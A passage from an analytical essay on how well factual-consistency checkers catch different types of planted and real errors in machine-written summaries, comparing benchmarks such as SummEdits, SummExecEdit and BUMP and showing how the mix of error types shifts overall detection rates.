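Negation was the easiest type of error for every checker to catch. Laban and colleagues got a similar result with 125 simpler errors, 25 of each kind. On average, language models caught 56 percent of the negated sentences, 49 percent of the wrong numbers, 45 percent of the wrong dates, 44 percent of the wrong names and 39 percent of the wrong pronouns. The arc model was an exception, catching 28 percent of the negated sentences and 44 percent of the wrong names.

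These results seem to conflict with NegHalu, where small models did little better than guessing once a text contained a "not". NegHalu also includes correct texts with a negation, and one of its models rejected nearly all of them. In *SummEdits*, most inserted negations probably make the summary wrong, so a model that rejects every summary containing a "not" would do well. The wording can also reveal the error. In one edited summary, a sales agent provides information on insurance plans "but not on pricing", which is an odd detail to include in a summary.

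Part of the advantage may come from other errors in the same summaries. The shares of the four edit types add up to 166 percent of the inconsistent summaries, so many contain more than one type. Average accuracy rose from 59 percent for summaries with one type of edit to 74 percent for those with all four. If inserted negations appeared alongside other edits more often than changed names did, they would seem easier to detect than they are.

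Every checker in the table also works on sentences or whole texts. If a triple checker's extractor drops the "not", a judge that handles negation well does not help.

### Harder edits and newer models

*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) made the test harder by having a model replace just one passage in each summary, then discarding changed dates, changed numbers and antonyms as too easy. The best models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified about 74 percent of the 4,241 summaries correctly, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4 on *SummEdits*. The paper tested more than twenty models, and all of them missed the same 60 faulty summaries. These mostly contained unsupported information, wrong inferences from the document, or slight shifts in meaning, few of which would show up as a wrong name.

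Bai and colleagues planted errors of six types and asked models to name the type of each. They also trained a small model, InFi-Checker, on similar planted errors. The table compares it with two OpenAI models.

| Type of error | o3 | GPT-5 | InFi-Checker (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 80% | 64% | 95% |
| Entity | 62% | 57% | 90% |
| Circumstance | 59% | 62% | 79% |
| Coreference | 44% | 42% | 95% |
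| Discourse link | 0% | 17% | 87% |
| Outside information | 82% | 61% | 100% |
| No error | 80% | 41% | 89% |

Both OpenAI models score lowest on discourse links. Despite its 0 percent, o3 may have noticed some reversed causes but labeled them predicate errors, as Pagnoni and colleagues' workers sometimes did. Both models predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

### What planted errors cannot show

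When people plant errors in a test set, they decide how many there are of each type. *BUMP* has 98 coreference errors among the 693 edits for which it assigned the error type, but only one among the 196 for which annotators could choose. Neither number shows how often a model makes this mistake.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones of the same type. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that the simple artificial errors in common training sets don't reflect the errors that models make on XSum. The antonym rules produced sentences that a summariser is unlikely to write, such as one about children decorating eggs on the lawn of the "black house". But the edits in *BUMP* were harder to detect than model-made errors. Most checkers had an AUROC between 50 and 70 on BUMP, compared with 70 to 84 on QAGS-C, which contains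 machine-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles.

A checker trained on planted errors can learn to recognise the way they were planted. When Chen and colleagues added about 35,000 altered sentences to FactCC's training data, its detection of planted antonyms in one set of machine-written summaries rose from 9 to 80 percent. On the same summaries without planted errors, its accuracy went from 88.3 to 88.1 percent. On three other sets of unaltered summaries, its accuracy rose by between 1 and 4 points.

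InFi-Checker's lead over GPT-5 also shrinks on real errors. On planted errors, its better version averages 92 percent, compared with 49 for GPT-5. On Pagnoni and colleagues' summaries, where the task was only to accept or reject, it scores 77.2 to GPT-5's 76.5. The easier task explains part of the drop, but the lead on planted errors is still a poor guide to the lead on real ones.

Some checkers may respond to editing rather than to errors. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* reports that certain measures change more after a harmless edit than after a false statement is corrected. Most of them also give a summary a higher score when an empty sentence is added. A test with only harmful edits can't detect this weakness, so it helps that *SummEdits* and Chen and colleagues' sets include harmless ones.

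### How common each type is

Kryściński and colleagues studied the output of summarisers from before 2020 and found that most errors were wrong names, numbers or pronouns. Errors of negation and common sense were less frequent. The researchers used these findings to choose FactCC's artificial errors but didn't publish counts.

Pagnoni and colleagues collected labels that give counts for each type of error except negation, which has no category of its own. The table compares an early neural summariser, BART from 2019, and the best of the four models on XSum. The percentages in a column do not add up to 100 because they are rounded, some errors fall outside the categories, and some summaries contain several types of error.

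| | Early model, CNN/DailyMail | BART, CNN/DailyMail | Best model, XSum | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 75% | 24% | 84% | 60% |
| *Of these:* predicate | 11% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Entity | 46% | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| Circumstance | 13% | 8% | 23% | 13% |
| Coreference | 15% | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| Discourse link | 5% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Outside information | 14% | 17% | 38% | 27% |
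| Grammar | 24% | 17% | 3% | 12% |

BART made fewer errors of every type, but some types fell more than others. If the percentages are shares of the faulty summaries, entity errors fell from about 34 to 6 per hundred summaries, while coreference errors fell only from 11 to 8. Coreference errors became the most common type. XSum summaries have almost no errors in how statements are linked, because each summary is a single sentence.

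The mix of errors also depends on who does the labelling. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine collections of labelled summaries and found different mixes even where two groups of annotators had labelled summaries from the same models. They also found 100 summaries that were labelled consistent in one collection and inconsistent in another. Their comparison of checkers by error type leaves out discourse errors because they are uncommon, so it can't show whether any checker finds them.

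Newer models also made errors that were harder to find. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval's balanced accuracy was 80 percent on summaries from the oldest models but 62 percent on those from BART and other models of the same period. Tang and colleagues explain that the old models made obvious mistakes, such as repetition.

There is little evidence on the mix of error types for the language models of 2025 and 2026. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* counts errors by type, but only in summaries of reports on the removal of blood clots after a stroke. Of the hallucinations, 45 percent gave the wrong side of the body and 31 percent gave the wrong vessel as the one reopened. About three quarters were therefore wrong details about a procedure that did take place, much like the wrong names and numbers of 2019. However, these reports repeat the same few terms,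 and the models were small.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a newer scheme for labelling errors in summaries of conversations, has a category for explanations that the summariser adds from outside the conversation, which older schemes don't single out. The explanation might be a definition, a correction of what a speaker said, or an invented reason why the speaker said it.

Annotators also find it hard to agree on where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked similar numbers of errors in the same summaries, but the overlap between their marks had an F1 score of at most 0.34. Google's Gemma 3 agreed with each of them less than they agreed with each other. If models have stopped making blatant errors and now mostly make debatable ones, counts of each error type will be even less certain than they were in 2021.

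This evidence does not establish whether the mix of error types has shifted for current models in general. BART's summaries give some reason to expect a larger share of errors between statements as models improve, and longer outputs create more opportunities for such errors. But strong models now handle pronouns well, so coreference errors may have declined again.

### How the mix changes the share of errors caught

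Even a check that doesn't change can catch a different share of errors when the errors themselves change. If wₜ is the share of errors that belong to type t, and rₜ the share of those that the check catches, the overall share caught is

> R = Σ wₜ rₜ

Suppose check A catches 70 percent of errors within a statement, 60 percent of errors involving outside information, but only 10 percent of errors between statements. Check B catches 60, 50 and 40 percent of the same three types. These rates are invented, but the mixes of error types in the next table come from Pagnoni and colleagues' labels. The mixes leave out grammar and unclassified errors and are scaled to add up to 100 percent.

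| Summaries | Within a statement | Between statements | Outside information | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model, CNN/DailyMail | 67% | 19% | 13% | 57% | 55% |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 41% | 41% | 19% | 44% | 50% |
| Best model, XSum | 60% | 0% | 40% | 66% | 56% |

With BART, for example, check A catches 0.41 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.60 = 0.44 of the errors. Its detection rate is 10 points higher than check B's on XSum but 6 points lower on BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries, although neither check has changed. Somebody choosing a checker for legal summaries would therefore need to label the errors in a sample of those summaries by type, and to know each checker's detection rate for every common type.
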